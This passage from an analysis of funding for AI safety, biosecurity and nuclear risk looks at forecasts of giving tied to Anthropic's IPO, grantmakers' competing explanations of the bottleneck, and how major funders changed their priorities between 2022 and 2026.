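| Anthropic's founders, all their wealth | $117 billion | 1.2% | $1.4 billion |
| Anthropic's employees | $60 billion | 20% | $12.0 billion |
| Total | | | $24.4 billion |

The result is about two thirds of Ransohoff's lower figure, and it may still be too high. The 5 percent is the minimum that American law requires private foundations to spend each year. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, said he suspects this rule will eventually apply to the OpenAI Foundation, in Asterisk's July 2026 public conversation *What should we do about all this AI money?* For now, TNW reports, the foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year, less than half a percent of its assets. If its spending stayed at $1 billion, the total in the table would fall to $14.4 billion.

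The rate for employees is also optimistic. Allardice and Goldberg (2026) say in *AI is creating a new wave of philanthropists* that donor-advised funds pay out around a quarter of their assets each year, but that a substantial part of this goes to other donor-advised funds. David Goldberg is the president of Founders Pledge, which advises this kind of donor and would like them to give sooner.

The founders' pledges are the least certain part of the forecast. Canelakes reports that Anthropic describes them in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. If the founders gave nothing, Ransohoff's lower figure would drop by a quarter, to $28 billion. Even if the founders honor their pledges, they may have to wait up to a year to sell most of their shares, and employees may have to wait up to 180 days. Little of this money is likely to reach charities before spring 2027.

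Ransohoff's projection also covers every cause. Giving 5 percent of the $37 billion to AI safety would double Manifund's total for the field in 2026, and giving about an eighth of 1 percent to nuclear risk would double philanthropy in that field. Nobody knows what the real shares will be. Berger expects historically large increases in AI safety, and many of these donors work on AI and worry about it. But Anthropic's early corporate gifts include $50 million for charities in the San Francisco area, $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, and $150 million for a fellowship that places young workers in non-profits. A projection for all philanthropy is therefore not enough to conclude that any particular gap in these three fields is about to close.

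### Three accounts of the bottleneck

Ransohoff thinks American charities, which already receive about $600 billion a year, could absorb another $50 billion without much trouble. She is less sure that there are $50 billion worth of projects these donors would want to fund. If there aren't, they won't spend the money. Grantmakers in AI safety disagree about what would limit spending in their field.

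EA Funds believes the main shortage is of organisations, which turn money into work by hiring people and running projects. AI safety has plenty of courses and fellowships, but much less help for anyone who wants to start something new. Good founders are hard to find, though EA Funds argues that their number isn't fixed. Someone with a safe job may not want to spend months raising money for an idea that might fail. Reliable early funding reduces the time and risk involved, so more people would probably try.

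The Transformative AI Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund's successor, is based on this argument. EA Funds says a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project goes ahead, and many large funders don't make grants that small. The fund will usually give less than $150,000, rarely more than $300,000, and nothing above about $1 million for the foreseeable future. It accepts applications from anyone at any time, since it expects many of its best grants to be for ideas it would never have thought to request. It expects most grants to achieve little or nothing, and an occasional large success to make up for them. Its seed money of about $1 million would pay for 40 first grants of $25,000, or six of $150,000.

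Coefficient Giving says that its staff's time is the main limit on its impact. It is hiring "aggressively" because it doesn't expect faster decisions alone to keep up with its plans. It has about 180 staff and gave away a little over $1 billion in 2025, or nearly $6 million per employee. At that ratio, which is only a rough guide, giving away $37 billion a year would take more than 6,000 people. Some causes need far fewer because a funder can give a very large sum to a proven health charity after one investigation, but AI safety has few charities like that.

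New donors may make the shortage worse. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford University who took part in the conversation with Berger, finds that rich people in Silicon Valley want to be effective, to spend their money within their lifetimes and to avoid employing a large staff. He thinks they can usually manage only two of these. His solution is to give through organisations such as Coefficient Giving, which would need more staff as a result. Berger expects new donors to follow the advice of existing organisations like his less than half the time, so many of them will need their own grantmakers. The OpenAI Foundation has already hired one of his colleagues, Jacob Trefethen, to lead its work on using AI to prevent disease, which increased the foundation's capacity but reduced that of Berger's organisation.

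Caleb Parikh, who led the Long-Term Future Fund, doubts that time spent evaluating grants is the largest constraint. In the post announcing the fund's closure, he argues that the AI safety community most needs to get better at noticing important ideas that others underrate and acting on them decisively. Full-time grantmakers spend little time building organisations or doing technical work, so they may lack the knowledge to back a good idea that has low status. The fund therefore relied mostly on people who did such work as their main job and made grants on the side.

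EA Funds has chosen the opposite arrangement for the new fund. It thinks its Animal Welfare Fund did well recently because a full-time head took over and hired a strong team, and it wants to repeat that in AI safety. Parikh, who is advising the new fund, agrees that full-time staff are better at handling many small applications. But if he is right about the larger problem, hiring more grantmakers will distribute more money without making the grants much better.

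A fund can also have the money, staff and a good idea to support, yet not make the grant because of the risks and time involved. He says some of the grants he was most excited about went to individuals, for-profit companies or work close to political advocacy. These grants created legal and reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund, and took up a disproportionate amount of time. He gradually became less willing to consider them.

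Each explanation supports what its proponent was already doing. EA Funds was raising money for start-up grants, Coefficient Giving was recruiting, and Parikh was leaving his job running a fund. The evidence from 2026 doesn't settle which explanation is right. Coefficient Giving's spending rose after it simplified its approvals, which suggests that staff time had been a constraint, but its budget was growing too. Resolution drew its founding team largely from people already working on alignment, which suggests a shortage of people as well as organisations. Parikh's claim is the hardest to check, because an idea that nobody noticed doesn't appear among the rejected applications. Funders could look for successful organisations they initially turned down or ignored, and ask what they missed.

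If organisations are scarce, a donor with money now does more good by funding a new one than by giving more to a well-funded group. If grantmakers' time is scarce, a donor who can assess projects independently has more to offer than one who gives Coefficient Giving another million dollars. On Parikh's account, the donor should look for people with unusual knowledge of the work and let them make some of the decisions.

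### Whether to spend before the money arrives

Coefficient Giving argues that money is worth more to organisations today than in two years because they need time to hire, plan and expand. EA Funds adds that large grants to established groups are possible only because of earlier small grants. EA Funds also cites Ransohoff's view that the next 12 to 18 months will have a disproportionate effect on whether the field grows large enough in time. Berger also argues for spending sooner because future donors may fill many of today's best gaps.

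Early grants could create room for more funding later. Suppose the existing organisations in a field have all the money they can use well, and twenty people want to start new ones and need $100,000 each. The field then has room for at most $2 million this year. If four of the twenty succeed and each can use $3 million next year, the field will have room for $12 million. Without the early grants, it would have no room next year, leaving aside any new founders.

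Whether the start-up grants meet the funding bar depends on who else gives next year. If the grants alone do half as much good as the same money spent at the bar, the loss is equivalent to $1 million. If new donors arrive next year with at least $12 million, and their money would also do half as much good without the new organisations, then having four organisations ready to use $12 million is worth an extra $6 million. Under these assumptions, the early grants break even if there is a one-in-six chance that the new donors will arrive.

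| Case | Room this year | Room next year | Chance of new money needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| No start-up grants | $2 million | $0 | |
| Grants made, and each success can use $3 million | $2 million | $12 million | 17% |
| Grants made, and each success can use $500,000 | $2 million | $2 million | 100% |

The last row reflects a common objection to the case for early spending. Organisations learn by starting small, and even a good new group can rarely spend millions well in its first two years. If growth is that slow, the grants in the example break even by the end of next year only if new money is certain to come.

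But slow growth is also a reason to start soon. If the four organisations need until the fourth year to use $3 million each, a donor who wants them ready by then can't wait until the third to start funding them. Timaeus took about three years to go from $143,000 in early funding to a merger into Resolution. The objection is therefore a weak one against a $25,000 pilot grant, but a serious one against Project Tailwind, which offers some founders $200 million or more. Coefficient Giving could reduce the risk by paying in stages, as it is doing with part of Resolution's grant.

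Geneva Global rejects the focus on start-ups because it thinks charities already run too many pilots. It would rather see funders combine strong organisations and expand proven work. This advice suits fields with well-tested programmes. AI safety has fewer of those, but it does have organisations that funders can expand, such as Epoch AI, which is roughly tripling its capacity with a new grant from Coefficient Giving. Funding such groups is a good alternative for donors who find few promising founders, if the groups' existing funders have left a gap.

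The other objection is that the money may not come. Longview's new nuclear programme already lost its expected funding once, when FTX collapsed. Anthropic's shares are a sounder basis for planning than FTX's promises were, because people can now sell them on a public market. Still, an organisation that hires twenty people because it expects donations in 2027 could have to dismiss them if the donations don't arrive until 2029.

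TNW argues that money for independent scrutiny of AI increasingly depends on the value of AI companies, so a fall in their shares would cut the budget just as the need for scrutiny grew. Whether the need grew would depend on why the shares fell. A serious accident would make safety work more urgent, whereas disappointing progress in AI would probably make it less urgent. In either case, grantees that had expanded to prepare for the new donors would be short of money.

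Some preparation is worthwhile even if the forecast is wrong. Allardice doubts that $50 billion a year will move, yet GiveDirectly is preparing for more donations. GiveDirectly sends money to poor households by mobile phone, and KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that it has raised investment for a supply chain that can provide many more phones, at about $15 each. The phones would be useful even if donations don't grow. Similarly, an AI safety group could improve its hiring or management before committing to a much larger payroll.

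### Biosecurity and nuclear risk

Coefficient Giving's statement about staff time covers biosecurity as well as AI safety, because one team leads both. The organization also says the two fields have more promising projects than people to work on them. This is consistent with its biosecurity call, where many of the suggested projects lacked a team. A donor who can judge a respirator design or a plan to screen DNA orders could help by funding proposals that Coefficient Giving's staff have no time to investigate.

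EA Funds says it leaves most biosecurity and nuclear work out of its new fund because it sees fewer opportunities there and has little expertise of its own. The second reason weakens the first, since a team without specialists will probably hear about fewer good projects. The exclusion is therefore better evidence that grantmakers are scarce than that projects to fund are scarce.

In the nuclear field, the case for early money depends much less on what new donors will do. Toma feared that the field would lose experts it already had, whereas EA Funds wants to create organisations that don't yet exist. In the invented example, a year without start-up grants leaves the field no larger. But a nuclear field that could use $45 million well this year might be able to use only $40 million next year if some of its experts left. A gift that keeps good people in their jobs therefore has value even if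 no large amount of AI money follows.

Toma left open how well the existing nuclear organisations could absorb a large influx of money. The consortium's first call showed that plenty of people would propose work, but because it capped each request, it is weak evidence of what would happen if a single new donor offered the field another $45 million a year. Such a donor would do well to increase its grants over several years, starting with the organisations most likely to lose staff.

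## How recommendations changed between 2022 and 2026

A donor advisor may change its recommendations because expected funding has changed, or because it has a new estimate of the funding gap, a different view of the risk, or different staff. Other donors need to know the reason, because they can reasonably leave a field too if the advisor left after someone else filled the gap, but the gap may have grown if the advisor left because its only specialist resigned.

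The table compares what four organisations supported in each field at three points in time. Longview's percentages for 2022 and 2024 come from its public fund's grants. Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* (2022) and Longview Philanthropy list these grants and their amounts.

| Organisation | Period | AI safety | Biosecurity | Nuclear risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | 2022 | Alignment research, AI policy | Far-UVC light, US biodefence policy | $500,000 for Longview's nuclear work |
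| | 2024 | $168 million | $30 million | No dedicated programme |
| | 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | Over $150 million by September | No dedicated programme |
| Longview | 2022 | 40% | 34% | 9% |
| | 2024 | 57% | No grant for biosecurity alone | 20% |
| | 2026 | Programme with six grantmakers | No separate programme | Programme with four grantmakers |
| Founders Pledge | 2022 | Agreements on military AI | | International stability |
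| | Around 2024 | US-China dialogue, AI governance | Blueprint Biosecurity, IBBIS | US-China dialogue |
| | 2026 | Tests for regulators, coordination | Filling gaps alongside Coefficient Giving | Dialogue among great powers |
| Long-Term Future Fund and its successor | 2022 | Eligible | Eligible | Eligible |
| | 2024 | Main focus in practice | Two of nine borderline grants | Eligible |
| | 2026 | Main focus | Only where it meets AI | Only where it meets AI |

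Another 17 percent of Longview's public fund went to general research on long-term risks in 2022. In 2024, 23 percent went to two groups that work across fields.

The table omits the Survival and Flourishing Fund because the only detailed count of its grants by field covers 2025. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts AI at 86 percent of the money and biosecurity at about 7.5 percent. Catastrophic risks outside those two fields received about $161,000, or half a percent. The author had the impression that nuclear risk used to get more, but had not analysed earlier years in the same depth. The author classified organisations by their work in the previous two years because many past grantees had recently turned to AI. Some of the shift may therefore have come from existing grantees changing their focus.

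### Open Philanthropy's higher bar

In November 2022, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) paused most new commitments to AI safety, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism. FTX had just collapsed, and Open Philanthropy's own available assets had lost almost half their value over the year, according to Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*. The fall in Meta's share price caused much of the loss.

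Open Philanthropy's *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”* explains how the organization chose a new funding bar before lifting the pause. Team leads ranked nearly all the grants of the previous 18 months, and the combined list also included some grants by FTX-linked funders. One grant ranked above another if Open Philanthropy would choose to make that grant when it could make only one. Staff sometimes split a grant into parts, so the first $1 million could rank much higher than the second.

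Open Philanthropy then divided the list into tiers and calculated the cost of funding everything down to each tier. It decided to fund anything at least as good as the weakest grants in tier 4. It would also fund tier 5 grants under some conditions, such as when a grant took little time to investigate. About 40 percent of its recent grant dollars would have reached tier 4, and about 70 percent tier 5. Its best estimate was that 55 percent would have qualified under this policy.

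Open Philanthropy raised its bar because other funders had less to give and there were more good applicants than before. It did not think the other 45 percent had been bad grants. A donor who still accepted the old bar had more to choose from in 2023, since Open Philanthropy was giving up between 30 and 60 percent of the grants it used to make.

The new bar also depended on how fast Open Philanthropy wanted to spend. With the same ranking, it would have set a lower bar if it had planned to spend faster. It considered budgets that would use up its capital for these fields in 20 to 50 years. If the investments earned 5 percent a year after inflation, it could spend about 8 percent of the starting capital each year for 20 years, or 5.5 percent for 50 years. It chose a bar that would let spending roughly double before reaching the 20-year rate, which implies that it was spending about 4 percent,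 a rate at which the capital would never run out.

Open Philanthropy chose the slower spending rate because it expected good opportunities to grow faster than its capital for a few years. Until then, Berger says, a shortage of good projects had been the main limit on its spending in these fields. By 2022 the fields could use more money, but Open Philanthropy had less to give. The fall in available money and a new estimate of the funding gap are therefore both well-supported causes of the higher bar.

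The fall in assets delayed Open Philanthropy's growth but didn't end it. In early 2022, it planned to triple its annual giving from roughly $400 million in 2021 to about $1.2 billion by 2025, but it dropped that goal in 2023. According to *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger 2024), it was giving more than $750 million a year by March 2024. In 2025, it gave more than $1 billion.

Several readers wanted Open Philanthropy to publish its ranking of past grants. One argued that the lower tiers would show other funders which work it was likely to stop supporting. Another replied that people would judge a whole organisation by the tier of one grant, and that donors looking for gaps would also need to see the proposals Open Philanthropy had rejected. People at several grantees, including Rethink Priorities and Lightcone, said they would be happy for their own tiers to be public. Open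 Philanthropy's post gave only the percentages, because Open Philanthropy had defined the bar by comparison with particular grants its staff knew. Other donors lost out, because a list of tier 5 grants would have been a good place to look for marginal grants in AI safety and biosecurity.

The growth since 2024 has several possible causes. Coefficient Giving cites the earlier arrival of advanced AI and the need to prepare for new donors, and its own budget was also growing. The current head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking took over around March 2025, shortly before the largest increases. Outsiders cannot separate the new leader's effect from that of the larger budget, which arrived at about the same time.

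Coefficient Giving also changed what it wanted to fund in biosecurity. Its 2022 highlights included research at Columbia University on far-UVC light, which it placed outside its core priorities in its 2026 call. It put more weight on safeguards against weapons made with AI because its view of the risk had changed. It explains that AI could make it easier for malicious people to develop new biological weapons. It has not said why it made far-UVC light a lower priority. It may have decided that existing grants were enough for now, or that simpler equipment would be ready sooner.

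### Longview's nuclear programme after New START

The public fund's nuclear share rose from 9 percent in 2022 to 10 percent in 2023 and 20 percent in 2024. These percentages can mislead because the fund was very small. Its first round totalled $175,000, while *New Nuclear Security Grantmaking Programme at Longview Philanthropy* describes a single $1.6 million commitment to the Council on Strategic Risks in the same year. Longview's nuclear programme is a better guide to what Longview thought the field needed.

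That programme began in response to MacArthur's exit. Longview expected the loss of funding to leave many exceptional people in need of support, and saw a chance to refocus the field on the worst risks. Its grant to the Council on Strategic Risks was mainly for weapons procurement and deployment policies that would make a conflict less likely to escalate. Smaller amounts paid for a fellowship to train new staff and a pilot project on calculating the effects of nuclear weapons. Giving What We Can reproduces a later description of the nuclear fund, whose aims included strengthening the field through fellowships and helping key organisations survive and expand.

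In 2026, Longview Philanthropy prioritises two other subjects: how AI-enabled targeting, weapons in space and advanced missile defence affect nuclear deterrence, and arms control after New START. That treaty, the last major one limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired early in the year with no successor under negotiation. The fund now lists support for the field's infrastructure among the other areas it will consider, along with escalation control and the consequences of nuclear use.

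A changed view of the risk explains much of this. Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025) noted that President Trump was unlikely to negotiate a major treaty without China. It added that China had turned down talks the year before, citing American weapons sales to Taiwan. In the same article, Carl Robichaud, who runs Longview's programme, argued for reinvesting in people who understand both the technology and the politics. When no government is negotiating, work on what a future treaty could contain may depend more on private donors.

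The fund's priorities changed less than the two lists suggest. The first grant in 2022 was already about weapons policy and escalation, and training experts is still one of the fund's three main methods. In its older description, Longview also warned that AI could complicate decisions about nuclear weapons. It paid for a project on AI in nuclear command and control, described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST launching new initiative with support from Longview Philanthropy*. Robichaud said he liked the project because it aimed for concrete steps, when so many people only ask for more research.

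The other three causes have less support. Matthew Gentzel, one of the programme's first two grantmakers, had worked at OpenAI and for the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. His interests may have drawn the programme towards AI, but he joined well before it adopted its current priorities. Longview's nuclear budget shrank after FTX collapsed and later recovered, but this had more effect on how much it could give than on which subjects it chose. A larger funding gap can't be the reason either, because Longview's estimate of nuclear philanthropy rose from under $40 million a year around the end of 2024 to about $45 million in its newest estimate.

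Longview's retreat from biosecurity is much harder to explain. Biosecurity received about a third of the public fund's money in both 2022 and 2023. In August 2023 the fund, then called the Longtermism Fund, announced $180,000 for two biosecurity projects (Longtermism Fund, 2023). One aimed to discourage biological weapons programmes, and the other helped pay a research director's salary. In 2024 Longview still called biosecurity one of its three core areas, but the public fund's only grant to mention it went to a think tank that also advises on AI.

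By 2026, Longview Philanthropy described its grantmaking as an AI programme and a nuclear programme. Its *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* lists six AI grantmakers and four nuclear ones, but none for biosecurity. Yet its *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future* still names biological threats among the risks it works on. Longview may now treat biosecurity as part of AI, since its public fund's 2025 grants included research on whether AI could help people misuse biology. It may also have lost its biosecurity specialists, or decided that Coefficient Giving had the field covered. Longview has not given a reason, so donors can't infer from the missing programme that it thinks biosecurity has enough money.

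Longview Philanthropy's private AI fund raised $20 million in its first nine months, according to *Frontier AI Fund*, though Longterm Wiki reports only $13 million. The fund paid out $11.1 million in that time, which is 56 percent of $20 million but would be 85 percent of $13 million. Its pace of spending is therefore weaker evidence of a long list of grants waiting for money than the lower total would suggest.

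### Founders Pledge and AI governance

Founders Pledge has moved towards dialogue and AI governance, but both were part of its plans from the start. When it launched the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund in 2022, it gave the example of an agreement between rival states on handling incidents involving autonomous weapons. It described international security as "a current specialty" and expected to cover more subjects as it hired people. The 2023 guide put research on nuclear deterrence first, including research on how to limit a war after it starts.

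Around 2024, Founders Pledge's *Reducing global risks* listed projects in all three fields. A $429,000 grant set up the Conclave on Great Powers and Extreme Risks, the US National Academies forum that coordinates unofficial dialogues. A group of donors and the fund gave the Carnegie Endowment $300,000 to work on US-China AI competition. Six members and the fund gave $550,000 to launch Global Shield, which lobbies governments to prepare for catastrophes of any kind. Founders Pledge also reported that the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab had earlier published evidence of how Chinese AI companies evade American chip export controls.

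AI plays a larger role in the 2025 grants. The table groups them by their stated purpose, so another reader might put one or two in a different group.

| Subject | 2025 grants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear risk | $690,000 | 41% |
| AI | $640,000 | 38% |
| AI and biosecurity together | $350,000 | 21% |
| Biosecurity alone | $0 | 0% |

At least 59 percent of the money therefore went to grants that involved AI. The true share is higher, because the $400,000 study of how to end a nuclear war also considers the effects of advanced AI. All five grants that Founders Pledge announced for the first half of 2026 concern AI, but they come from a post about its AI grantmaking, which does not show how much the fund gave to nuclear work in those months.

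Founders Pledge attributes the AI grants partly to a changed view of the risk. It says the dangers of advanced AI are "no longer hypothetical" and points to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that can break into computer networks without human help. It also identifies a new funding gap with a deadline: the EU AI Office needed manipulation tests before August 2026. This is a much more specific claim about room for more funding than the argument that AI is dangerous.

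Politics explains the turn towards new kinds of dialogue. Founders Pledge writes that some observers had expected the new American administration to favour arms control and cooperation in 2025, but that the opposite happened. It responded by trying new tactics and working in more countries. For example, it began a dialogue with experts from Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Those places control much of the production of advanced chips and chip-making equipment, and any agreement on AI would need their help.

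The fund also received about three times as much money in 2025 as in all its earlier years combined. The extra money let it make more grants, but doesn't explain why so many of them were about AI.

The change in priorities coincided with a change in staff. Christian Ruhl, who wrote the research on right-of-boom work, helped lead the fund through 2025 and part of 2026. Sammy Martin, who has a degree in artificial intelligence and had worked on forecasting AI risks, joined in 2025 and wrote the post on the 2026 grants. Founders Pledge doesn't connect the new priorities with either person, and it had published its main AI guide before Martin arrived. Still, the largest grant of 2025 came directly from Ruhl's nuclear research. If such grants stop now that he no longer leads the fund, the most likely reason is that nobody there is developing them, not that the funding gap has closed.

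### The Long-Term Future Fund closes

The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026, mainly because Caleb Parikh and its other managers had projects that felt more valuable to them than making grants. They also disliked the legal complications of the grants that excited them most. Parikh thought the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, so a new team should build its own reputation rather than take over the name.

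The fund was dividing about $3.7 million when it closed. The Long-Term Future Fund split the money as follows:

- About $2.8 million, or three quarters, goes to existing applicants and other projects within the old fund's scope, mostly through the first round of Lightcone Commons. The old managers have the final say.
- About $0.9 million goes to the Transformative AI Fund for its first grants.

Parikh says this arrangement avoids lowering the bar much just to spend the balance quickly. Most of the $2.8 million will still fund work on advanced AI.

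A shortage of money is a poor explanation for the Long-Term Future Fund's closure. Between January 2022 and April 2023, the fund paid out $12.16 million, more than a third of everything it gave in nine years, through 327 grants. The fund was smaller than it had been, but at that pace its remaining $3.7 million would have lasted about five months, and other people were willing to start a new fund straight away.

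A new view of the funding gap also played a part. When the fund began in 2017, few other funders supported AI safety. By 2026 several ran large programmes for the same kinds of applicants, which made it easier for the fund's managers to leave. But Parikh did not think AI safety had run out of good uses for money, and EA Funds says the new fund could use several times its seed grant. The documents point to a change in staff as the main cause.

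The successor, EA Funds' Transformative AI Fund, has a narrower scope. It will mostly support technical AI safety and governance, along with field-building and forecasting. A few grants may go to questions such as whether AI systems have experiences. For now, a biosecurity or nuclear project qualifies only if it also concerns AI. EA Funds explains that its team has limited expertise in other areas and sees fewer opportunities there. Only the second reason implies that the funding gap is smaller.

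The nuclear consortium's first call funded 12 of nearly 500 applications, which doesn't fit that claim well, although many of the rest may have been weak. The evidence in biosecurity is mixed. Coefficient Giving has raised its budget at least fivefold since 2024, so it must be finding grants it likes, but the more it funds, the less it leaves for a small fund. Its 2026 call also suggested many projects that had no team, so few applicants may be ready for a grant. By the argument EA Funds makes for AI safety, a shortage of ready applicants would be a reason to offer early money.

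The old fund had found biosecurity work worth considering. For example, its 2024 list of borderline grants included a project on technical standards for screening DNA orders. Under the new rules, an applicant with that project would have to show a connection with AI. That may be easy for DNA screening, since AI could help someone design a dangerous sequence, but it would be much harder for a project on cheap respirators.

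Nuclear researchers with small projects also have few funding options. The consortium doesn't accept requests below $50,000, and the Transformative AI Fund makes smaller grants but wants a link to AI. Someone who needs $20,000 to study how a crisis between India and Pakistan might escalate can still try Lightcone Commons or Founders Pledge. Longview Philanthropy's public fund, which had also covered all three fields, is making its last grants this year. Longview is directing its small donors to Giving What We Can's Risks and Resilience Fund, which Longview says it has not evaluated in depth.
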